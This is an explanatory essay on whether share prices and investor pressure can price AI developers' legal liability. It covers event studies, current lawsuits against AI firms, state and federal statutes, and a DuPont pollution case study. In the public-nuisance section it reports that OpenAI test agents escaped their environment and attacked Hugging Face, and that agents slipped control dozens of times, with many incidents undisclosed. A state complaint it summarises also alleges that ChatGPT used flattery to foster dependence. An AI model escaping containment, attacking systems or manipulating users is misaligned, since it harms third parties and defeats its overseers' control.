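# Whether capital markets can price AI liability well enough to make developers safer

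## How investors could reward safety before any court does

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm caused to others. A company that sells a dangerous drug or lets a factory leak may have to compensate the people it hurt, which is one reason companies take care. But courts are slow, and a lawsuit can arrive decades after the sale, when the managers who approved the product have retired.

Capital markets, where companies raise money by selling shares and bonds, can respond to legal risk before a court does. A share's price depends on what buyers expect the company to earn, and paying damages reduces those earnings. So if investors expect a company to face large claims, its shares should be worth less even before anyone has sued. The pressure that the price of a firm's shares, debt or insurance puts on managers to change their conduct is called market discipline.

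Some researchers want to use this pressure on AI companies, especially frontier developers, which train the most capable models. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that markets should be a key part of governing AI, alongside regulation. They describe several channels, including insurance and the checks investors make before investing. They don't claim that markets alone would protect the public.

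### Two companies and one lawsuit

Imagine two AI companies that are identical in every respect but one. Each would be worth $100 billion if testing were free and nothing went wrong, and each has a billion shares. One spends $1 billion on testing its models before release, and the testing removes the danger entirely. The other skips the tests and runs a 10 percent chance of an accident for which courts would make it pay $30 billion. (Ignore for now that money paid later is worth less today.)

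A buyer who knows all this values the careful company at $99 billion, or $99 a share. The careless company has saved $1 billion, but its expected loss is 10 percent of $30 billion, or $3 billion, so its shares are worth $97. Skipping the tests has therefore cost the owners $2 a share before any accident or lawsuit. If the managers promise to run the tests and buyers believe them, the price should rise to $99.

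Managers would care about $2 because many of them take part of their pay in shares. A lower share price also means a company raises less money when it sells new shares, which matters in an industry with bills as large as AI's. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold about 956 million new shares at $83 when it went public in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). A price 2 percent lower would have cost it roughly $1.6 billion.

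Outside the example, the mechanism needs all of the following:

1. The harm leads to a legal claim against the company.
2. The claim has a value today, even if no court will hear it for years.
3. Shareholders cannot escape it.
4. Investors learn of it.
5. The price moves early, while managers can still change course.
6. Managers respond.

The mechanism stops if any step fails, and some failures reverse it. Suppose victims could trace the accident to the careless company only one time in five. Its chance of having to pay drops from 10 percent to 2 percent, its expected cost drops to $0.6 billion, and its shares trade at $99.40, above the careful company's $99. Investors here correctly value the company that skipped its tests more highly, because skipping them is more profitable.

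Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a law paper, argues that under present law developers would probably escape liability for much of the harm that arises from many AI systems interacting, because nobody could establish whose system caused it.

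Claims are hardest to value when they are large enough for shareholders to notice. These are usually mass torts, in which many people bring injury claims against the same firm or firms over one product or event. Mass torts often begin as latent liability, meaning that the cause already exists but the claims have not yet arrived. Workers breathed in asbestos fibres decades before they fell ill, for example, so investors had to value claims from people who did not yet know they had any. A flaw in an AI model that millions of people already use would create the same kind of latent liability.

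Uncertainty of this sort might itself lower the price. Tomei and colleagues write an investor's valuation as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

where RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the possible returns and λ is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. For the careless company E(X) is $97 billion and σ(X) works out at $9 billion, so an investor with a λ of 0.1 would take off another $0.9 billion. It would be unwise to lean on this extra penalty. In periods of AI hype, as Tomei and colleagues themselves point out, λ is low. And a fund that owns shares in hundreds of companies can spread out the bad luck of any one of them, so it has little reason to charge for uncertainty about a single lawsuit.

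Even if investors value a claim correctly, they may not bear all of it. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so an accident costing $300 billion would cost the owners of a $100 billion company at most $100 billion. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages a court could award). It gives more weight to fierce competition, which pushes companies to focus on the short term.

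Now suppose investors can see the careless company's $1 billion saving in its accounts but cannot observe the danger. They know that one of the two companies is dangerous but not which one, so they subtract the average expected cost of $1.5 billion from the value of each. The careful company then trades at $97.50 and the careless one at $98.50. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the same problem in the AI industry and calls it adverse selection: responsible developers bear the cost of safety work, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less. The paper proposes credible audits by outsiders as a remedy.

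Securities law supplies part of the missing information, since a company that sells shares to the public must disclose its business and its risks. For years the best-known AI developers avoided this by raising money privately. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), written in March, predicted that the first of them to file for a listing would have to give the first legally enforceable account of how a frontier developer operates. In Tomei and colleagues' model, λ can move in either direction as the gap in knowledge between company and investor widens. Investors who know little may grow more cautious and mark the company down, or they may become overconfident and take on risks they would otherwise refuse.

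If a careless company's share price falls only on the day victims sue, the loss is borne by whoever owns the shares and runs the company that day, and they may not be the people who skipped the safety tests.

Finally, managers also weigh the gains from launching early. If skipping the tests brings a launch forward and wins $5 billion of extra business, the careless company is worth $102 billion after subtracting expected lawsuit costs, and its shareholders benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a current problem, since a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Even if the share price fully reflects expected damages, carelessness can still be more profitable.

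### Measuring what one piece of news did to a share

To learn whether investors price liability in practice, researchers have to separate one piece of news from everything else that moves a share. The standard method is the event study, a measurement of how far a share price moved on a piece of news beyond what the wider market explains. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the procedure. The researcher picks an event and a short window around it, often two days, because some news comes out after trading has closed. The next step is to estimate how the share normally behaves, usually from its trading in the months before:

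normal return = α + β × market return

Beta (β) is how strongly the share tends to move with the market, and alpha (α) is its average return on days when the market does not move. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return, which is the part of the share's movement that the market does not explain.

Suppose news breaks that thousands of people have sued an AI company. Its share price falls 6 percent that day, while the market falls 1 percent. With a beta of 1 and an alpha of zero, the share price would have been expected to fall 1 percent anyway, so the abnormal return is −6 − (−1) = −5 percent. (With a beta of 2, it would be −4 percent.) If the company was worth $100 billion the evening before, investors have marked it down by $5 billion because of the lawsuits. That figure is what investors expect to lose. It doesn't measure the total harm, because it leaves out any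 damage they expect the company never to pay for.

The method also measures only the part of the news that investors had not expected. If investors think a company has a 60 percent chance of losing a $10 billion case, its market value should already be $6 billion lower. If the company loses, its value falls by only the remaining $4 billion on the day of the verdict, so looking at that day alone would put the cost of losing at less than half its true size. If the company wins, its value rises by $6 billion, even though the verdict brings in no money.

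MacKinlay shows the effect in 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies of the Dow Jones Industrial index. The average abnormal return on the day was 0.97 percent when profits beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5 percent, −0.68 percent when they fell short by that much, and −0.09 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, when they came in roughly as forecast. Some of the bad news had leaked out early. Shares of the companies that fell short had already lost 0.86 percent against the market over the previous twenty trading days, more than on the day itself.

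Lawsuits are probably worse than earnings in this respect, since a big case comes out in pieces over years of filings and hearings. MacKinlay warns that event studies have been less useful where investors partly anticipated the event. His example is new regulation, which politicians debate in public while prices adjust gradually as it becomes more likely. A small fall on the day of a verdict could therefore mean that investors didn't care, or that they had already priced in the case. Looking at longer periods would catch more of the slow adjustment but add a lot of noise. For a true effect of 1 percent across 50 companies, MacKinlay puts the chance of detecting it at 94 percent with daily returns, 35 percent with weekly returns and 12 percent with monthly ones.

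The noise is worse still with one company and one event, and MacKinlay thinks such tests are unlikely to be useful. If the share's own daily movements have a standard deviation of 2 percent, chance alone produces an abnormal return as large as the earlier −5 percent, up or down, about one day in 80. If the standard deviation is 4 percent, it does so about one day in five.

### Which developers have a price to watch

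Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, so they had eleven trading days of history by 4 December. In his earnings example, MacKinlay used 250 trading days to estimate each share's normal behaviour. For companies without that history, such as newly listed ones, researchers can assume an alpha of zero and a beta of one, as in the worked example above, but MacKinlay recommends this only when necessary.

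SpaceX has a longer record, with about 120 trading days since it joined Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 (Popa, 2026, *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut*). It counts as a frontier developer because it bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February (Bloomberg, 2026, *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO*). Its share price also reflects its rocket and satellite internet businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta have many years of daily prices, but their AI models are part of much larger advertising businesses.

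These companies are so large that all of these prices are imprecise measures of expected liability. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion at its offering and SpaceX's at about $1.9 trillion the day before Anthropic's debut. A 5 percent abnormal return would mean that investors had changed their estimate of future costs by $75 billion at Anthropic, or $95 billion at SpaceX. The $3 billion of expected damages in the two-company example would move Anthropic's shares by 0.2 percent, too little to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

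OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is still private and has no daily price. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Until then, investors put a value on it only when it raises money. It did so in March 2026 and again on 6 November, when it raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to unnamed sources cited by Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. A single negotiated number therefore reflected investors' response to eight months of news. In September, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that investors were offering $1.2 trillion while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. With a gap of $300 billion, a discount for legal risk would have to be enormous to be noticeable.

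With so little trading to go on, most of the evidence has to come from older industries that have been through mass torts. The questions are whether prices fell early enough for managers to choose differently, whether they fell by more than carelessness saved or earned, and whether managers responded. In the example, the careless company's market value would have to fall before the model's release by more than the $1 billion saved on testing, and the company would then have to run the tests.

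## What AI developers can be sued for, and what it has cost them

Investors can price a developer's liability only for harms that someone can sue over. A real victim has to fit the harm into a recognised legal claim and prove every part of it, a step the two-company example skipped by having the courts make the careless company pay $30 billion. The main claims against AI developers are copyright infringement, negligence, product liability, public nuisance and breach of consumer protection law. The largest known payment over an AI model so far was for copyright infringement, which has the least to do with safety of these claims.

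### Copyright, and the one large bill so far

Under US law, a copyright plaintiff must show that they own a work and that the defendant copied it. The plaintiff does not have to prove a financial loss, because they can ask for statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for each work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. AI developers usually defend themselves by arguing fair use, a rule that permits some unlicensed copying depending on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

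Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022, and three authors sued it in August 2024. In June 2025 the judge ruled that training a model on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled that September for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books. At trial, statutory damages on that many books could have ranged from $360 million to $72 billion. The court gave final approval to the settlement in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

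The settlement came to about 0.8 percent of the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic that month, and about 0.1 percent of its value at the November 2026 offering. The claim was unusually easy to price because each download left a record and Congress had set the range of damages per book. The claim gave Anthropic a reason to buy its books, but no reason to test its models for danger.

Courts have not settled whether training itself infringes copyright. Two California judges found fair use in June 2025, though one of them thought such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

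### Negligence, and the trouble with causation

People who believe a chatbot injured them or a relative often sue for negligence. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, that this lapse caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

The largest group of these cases is in San Francisco. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated private suits against OpenAI as of 1 December. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, filed three suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. It is still unsettled whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, as KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes.

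Causation is the obvious difficulty for plaintiffs. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the link between someone else's carelessness and the death, except where that person had a special duty towards the deceased or could foresee the suicide. OpenAI used a version of this defence against the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, arguing that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a case in which the alleged link is more direct. The parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

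When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the developer generally doesn't have to pay for the harm unless it could have foreseen the crime. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI cites chat logs connected to the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. OpenAI's lawyers will probably argue that the gunman was responsible. A plaintiff's best evidence of foresight may come from the developer's own safety research, which gives developers a reason not to study dangers or publish what they find.

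Some victims may never sue an AI developer because they never learn what part its model played in the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses a model to find a software flaw and write malware. They also find little consensus about how to make AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency and testing. Without an agreed standard, a jury has little to measure a developer's conduct against, and investors can't predict what it will decide.

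Some losses cannot be recovered in negligence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away, because they had suffered no injury to people or property. If a model caused an outage that closed thousands of shops for a week, many of the owners could be denied compensation for the same reason. The developer's expected liability would then be far smaller than the damage.

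### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability spares victims from having to prove carelessness. The maker of a defective product must pay for injuries that the defect causes, even if the company took reasonable care. (Much of the argument about care returns by another door, because courts often judge a design by whether a safer alternative was feasible.)

A product liability claim requires a product, and American courts have traditionally thought of products as physical goods. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled on a case brought by two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. The court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. A chatbot's bad medical advice is much like the text of that book, but a flaw in its design, such as failing to check a user's age, is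 more like a defect in a machine.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against Character Technologies proceed where they arose from defects in its chatbot app rather than from the ideas and expressions in it. Sewell Setzer's mother had sued after the 14-year-old died by suicide following long conversations with one of the company's chatbots. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the distinction.

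Florida's attorney general is now testing the theory against OpenAI, which the state sued on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance and deceptive practices among the suit's ten counts. Florida is seeking damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, and it has also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. If the claim against Altman succeeds, it could matter a good deal for market discipline, because a manager who is personally liable has a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the share price.

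The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* compares the state's legal theory to the opioid cases, in which drug companies had to pay for how they marketed their pills and for failing to warn of known risks. The comparison suggests that plaintiffs could avoid the question of whether AI is a product, because a company can be liable for failing to warn either way.

### Public nuisance and the Hugging Face attack

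A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares, such as the right to clean air or an unobstructed road. A government can bring the claim without proving each victim's losses. The main remedy is abatement, an order to stop the nuisance and correct it.

California sued OpenAI on this theory on 16 November 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a testing environment and spent two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of how OpenAI tested its models. It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed their protections, and ran them in a flawed environment that it didn't properly monitor. The state also alleges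 that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

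No outside criminal misused the model, and OpenAI itself announced on 21 July that its agents had broken in, so this case lacks two of the usual obstacles to a lawsuit. OpenAI also cannot defend itself by arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously, because a California statute, AB 316, has barred that defense since January 2026 for anyone who developed or used an AI system.

But the harm was modest. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), so a suit over the actual harm would probably yield small damages. The state must persuade a judge that unsafe testing threatens the wider public, including people no agent has yet attacked.

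Courts have disagreed about whether nuisance law stretches this far. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing the danger. They settled for $305 million in 2019. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to the sale of a lawful product. California's case against OpenAI is mostly about how the company ran its experiments, which might bring it closer to a traditional nuisance than the paint or opioid case.

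The complaint also includes a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. California also seeks restitution and the surrender of profits. The total penalty depends almost entirely on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents is one violation, the maximum for the two defendants is $400,000. If the judge instead counts one violation for every Californian whom OpenAI misled about its safety, and there were a million of them, the maximum is $5 billion. A count that high is a real possibility, since California courts have accepted high counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

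### Consumer protection law and the state lawsuits

A state suing under consumer protection law has less to prove than most injured plaintiffs. It must show that a business deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, but it usually doesn't have to show that anyone was injured.

The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in the complaints, which the same lawyers had worked on. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks the states filed separately because they want to try the cases before local juries.

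Zweifel-Keegan uses Arizona's complaint as a guide to the rest. Arizona alleges that OpenAI:

- made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight;
- hid design features that make users dependent, such as flattery and a human-like manner;
- sold an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks;
- offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
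- failed to secure its testing environments and concealed the resulting hacks.

Arkansas adds claims of negligence, public nuisance and defective design. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT already has protections for younger users and that policy should cover the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

The total penalties again depend on how violations are counted. Iowa wants up to $40,000 per violation, Nebraska $50,000 under a law on digital services for minors, and Idaho $5,000, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Iowa also wants OpenAI to suspend new tests of advanced models until outsiders have verified its safeguards, and Idaho wants a similar restriction. Such an order could easily cost a company racing to release its next model more than the fines.

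Deception claims under these laws penalize a company for not doing what it promised, so a developer can give the states less to sue over by publishing fewer safety commitments, even if its models are dangerous. Unfairness claims are more useful for making developers safer because they concern the testing itself, but it's less clear how a court would decide how much testing was enough.

More claims of this kind are likely. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* treats an earlier Kentucky complaint as a template that other states can adapt to their own statutes. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On the day the eight states sued, the US Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent document demands of more than 50 pages each to Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

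### Statutes that raise or limit the bill

California's main law on frontier developers, SB 53, adds very little expected liability. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, which focused more on liability. SB 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, and Schwarcz and Wolff note that it limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The $1 million limit is a thousandth of what the careless company saved by skipping its tests. It applies only to penalties under SB 53, so victims can still sue for negligence or a defective product without that limit.

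Schwarcz and Wolff think California was right to choose reporting over liability, since they doubt liability would make many AI systems safer. Reporting could still help anyone trying to price the risk, because it would show how often things go wrong.

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts it as one, including AI systems. The directive is due to cover products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. When the technology is too complex for them to prove the defect or its link to the injury, a court can presume either one if they show it is likely. Member states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability, and people whose injuries are slow to appear have up to 25 years to claim. Businesses can't claim under the directive,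 so it would not help shops that lost a week's income.

In the United States, Congress could eliminate some of this exposure by overriding state law. A proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws failed in the Senate in July 2025. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt, this time through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress*, 2025). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The states later brought all the lawsuits described above under state law. A federal ban would most directly threaten statutes written for AI, such as SB 53. Its wording would determine whether it also covered ordinary negligence and consumer protection law.

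Senators have also introduced conflicting bills on liability itself. The RISE Act, introduced by Cynthia Lummis in June 2025, would shield developers from many suits over mistakes made when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided the developer publishes details of the model. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that September, would define AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court. An investor who expected the RISE Act to pass would put a much lower value on future claims than one who expected the AI LEAD Act to pass.

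### How soon the lawsuits came

The time between a harm and the first lawsuit over it has been short in most of these cases.

| Harm | When it happened | Lawsuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 2026 | California v. OpenAI, November 2026 | 4 months |
| Death of Adam Raine | April 2025 | Parents v. OpenAI, August 2025 | 4 months |
| Death of Sewell Setzer | February 2024 | Mother v. Character Technologies, October 2024 | 8 months |
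| Florida State University shooting | April 2025 | Florida v. OpenAI, June 2026 | 13 months |
| Copying of pirated books | 2021–2022 | Authors v. Anthropic, August 2024 | 2 to 3½ years |

In the epilepsy case, the daughter died and her parents sued within the same year. A short gap between harm and lawsuit helps market discipline, because the managers responsible are probably still in charge.

The table includes only harms that have already surfaced, so it doesn't show how quickly AI harms surface in general. ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022, so a harm that takes ten years to appear cannot be in the table yet. The table also omits incidents that nobody outside the company hears about. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its 80-odd losses of control.

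Payment also comes long after a suit is filed. Anthropic's settlement won final approval about five years after the first downloads. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social networks, and the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026.

### What an analyst could put a number on

The Meta settlement can be used to make a rough estimate of OpenAI's liability. Florida and the eight states that sued in October have about 14 percent of the US population, and 14 percent of $18 billion is about $2.5 billion. If the 33 private suits cost $20 million each, which is a guess, they add $660 million. The total is roughly $3.2 billion, or about 0.25 percent of the $1.25 trillion at which investors reportedly valued OpenAI in November. The estimate leaves out California's suit and the chance that OpenAI wins, and it assumes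 no further plaintiffs, which is surely wrong. Even ten times as much would be about 2.5 percent of the company's value.

The calculation is much less useful for an accident worse than any so far. To value that liability, an analyst would need to know whether courts will treat a model as a product, how far nuisance law extends and whether Congress will intervene, and nobody knows these things yet. Small disagreements about them can reverse the result. The careless company in the two-company example saved $1 billion by skipping tests and took on $3 billion of expected liability. If there is only a 50 percent chance that the law would make it pay after an accident, the expected liability falls to $1.5 billion, and skipping the tests still makes the shares worth less. At 25 percent, it falls to $750 million, and skipping them makes the shares worth more. The break-even point is one in three,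 and two careful lawyers could easily disagree about whether the chance is above or below that.

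## What a future lawsuit is worth today: DuPont's decision of 1984

A lawsuit that a company will lose in twenty years costs its shareholders less than one it will lose next year, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. The two-company example ignored this. Investors can account for it with a formula:

expected liability = p × L ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here p is the probability that the company gets caught and has to pay, and L is the amount. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors could earn elsewhere, and t is the number of years until the payment.

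In the example, p was 10 percent and L was $30 billion, so the expected liability is $3 billion if the company pays at once. If r is 10 percent and the company pays after twenty years, that liability is worth about $450 million today. Skipping the tests saved $1 billion, so the careless company is worth more than the careful one. At that discount rate, skipping the tests is more profitable once the delay passes eleven and a half years, even if investors know everything and the courts work perfectly.

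In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026), Shapira and Zingales applied this reasoning to a real decision, using thousands of internal documents that the chemical company DuPont had to hand over in court.

### What DuPont knew

From 1951, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C-8, to make the non-stick coating Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. PFOA belongs to the PFAS family, known as "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down in nature. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and landfills.

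DuPont's toxicologists found in the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and by the end of the 1970s the company knew that the chemical built up in the human body. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that exposed rats had given birth to young with eye defects. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven exposed workers. Two of the babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils, and the company moved its female employees out of the unit. In 1984 employees quietly collected tap water from around the plant and found PFOA in it.

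Managers met to discuss the problem on 22 May 1984. They carried on as before rather than stop using PFOA or pay to reduce the emissions. Emissions rose from an estimated 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999, according to the environmental campaign group EWG (2003).

Schmid's *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984) records a consensus among DuPont managers that PFOA posed no health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure. They also agreed that corporate image and corporate liability would decide what they did next. They counted only the extra liability from that day on, since DuPont was "already liable for the past 32 years of operation".

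Outsiders learned of the problem only after a farming family, the Tennants, sued DuPont over the deaths of their cattle. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, found a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of company documents. A class action over drinking water followed in 2001, and its settlement paid for a health study that in 2012 linked PFOA to six diseases. In February 2017 DuPont announced that it would settle about 3,550 injury suits for $670.7 million.

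### The bill in 1984 money

DuPont's managers estimated that giving up PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million of yearly profit at risk. Shapira and Zingales value those profits through the end of PFOA production in 2013 at about $1.1 billion in 1984 dollars.

The cheapest way to reduce emissions was an incinerator, which would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At a discount rate of 5.6 percent after inflation, $1 million a year forever is worth about $17.9 million today. Adding the construction cost gives roughly $18.8 million, the figure in the study.

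The health costs came to at least $369 million, counting only the six diseases among the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and valuing each life lost at $3.6 million. This leaves out pain, environmental damage and everyone who lived farther away. The incinerator would have treated only the air emissions, which Schmid put at 16,000 of the 37,000 pounds released each year. Even so, it would have been worth building if it had prevented little more than 5 percent of the harm.

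DuPont's shareholders, however, would pay only what courts and regulators could extract. The study converts those payments to 1984 values at 9.8 percent, the interest rate on short-term US government debt at the time:

| Year paid | Payment | Amount | Divide by | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | West Virginia fine | $0.2 million | 3.4 | $0.1 million |
| 2005 | Drinking-water class action | $107 million | 7.1 | $15.0 million |
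| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | 7.1 | $49.1 million |
| 2005 | Federal settlement over unreported risks | $16.5 million | 7.1 | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | Injury suits | $670 million | 21.9 | $30.6 million |
| | Total | $1.14 billion | | $97 million |

Shapira and Zingales round the total to $100 million, two-thirds of which comes from the smaller payments in 2005. They sometimes describe the total as the 1984 value of $1 billion paid in 2017, but $1 billion paid entirely in 2017 would have been worth only $46 million in 1984.

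Building the incinerator would have made financial sense only if p × $100 million exceeded $18.8 million, which means p had to be above about 19 percent. Below that, the cheapest course for shareholders was to pollute and risk the lawsuits. Stopping production was never in their interest, because even if DuPont had been certain to be caught, stopping would have meant giving up $1.1 billion of profit to avoid $100 million of payments.

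An investor in 1984 who had read every internal document, could foresee the size and date of every payment, and thought DuPont had a 10 percent chance of having to make them would have put the expected liability at $10 million. The incinerator cost almost $19 million, so news that DuPont was building one should have lowered the company's value by about $9 million. A more patient investor would have reached the same answer, because the calculation already extends 33 years ahead. DuPont's executives also held options on about 1.5 million of its shares, so they too stood to gain from not building it.

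Some shareholders might have accepted a lower return to keep a toxic chemical out of other people's tap water, but Shapira and Zingales doubt that a shareholder vote would have changed the decision. One large shareholder had too much money at stake, and DuPont would probably not have told the others what it knew.

### What the delay was worth

Suppose DuPont had made the same $1.14 billion of payments all at once. Their value in 1984, and the break-even probability, would have depended on when:

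| Years after the decision | Value in 1984 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $717 million | about 3% |
| 10 | $449 million | 4% |
| 20 | $176 million | 11% |
| 33 | $52 million | 36% |

With a five-year delay, even a 3 percent chance of having to pay would have justified the incinerator. The study makes a similar calculation by moving each actual payment ten years earlier, which raises the total to $255 million and lowers the break-even probability to 7.4 percent. (For a shift of twenty years it gives $746 million, but the same arithmetic produces about $650 million.)

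DuPont could also influence p and t. A company lawyer ran workshops on what employees should avoid writing down about PFOA. When its scientists asked for money in 1991 to study the health effects further, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Even after the pollution came to light in the early 2000s, the largest payment took about sixteen years, partly because DuPont filed many motions and asked the court to wait for its own investigation.

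### How reliable the 19 percent is

The discount rate is open to dispute. A long-term interest rate seems a better match than a short-term one for payments decades away. The study's appendix gives the ten-year government rate on the day of the meeting as 13.5 percent. At that rate, the payments were worth only $43 million in 1984 and the incinerator $11.8 million, so the break-even probability rises to 27 percent. With 4 percent interest and 2 percent inflation, that probability would be about 13 percent. The rate affects the break-even probability less than it affects the value of the payments, because most of the incinerator's cost also lay in the future. An AI developer pays for safety tests before a release, so a high discount rate would reduce the present value of its expected liability but not the cost of the tests.

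The study may also count part of the 2005 costs twice. WaterWorld's *DuPont reaches settlement with C-8 class action group* (2004) gave a range of $107 million to $343 million for the whole class settlement. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *DuPont fined $16.5 million by the EPA [US Environmental Protection Agency]* describes a reserve of $108 million and medical monitoring of up to $235 million, which add up to the same $343 million maximum. Using $343 million instead of $457 million raises the break-even probability to 23 percent.

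However, the study ends in 2017, and the payments continued after that. DuPont (2021) announced another settlement, for $83 million, covering the remaining Ohio injury cases. Fortune (2023) reported one of $110 million with the state of Ohio, most of it connected to the same plant. The trade site Nip Impressions mentions $1.19 billion for water providers. DuPont (2025) put a settlement with New Jersey at about $500 million in present value, and DuPont (2026) put one with North Carolina at about $355 million. In June 2026 the EPA (2026) announced a $450 million settlement with Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's PFOA business.

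Together these come to almost $2.7 billion, more than twice the table's total, but they add only about $63 million in 1984 money. Counting them all lowers the break-even probability to 12 percent, though many concern other plants or firefighting foam, which an incinerator in West Virginia would not have affected.

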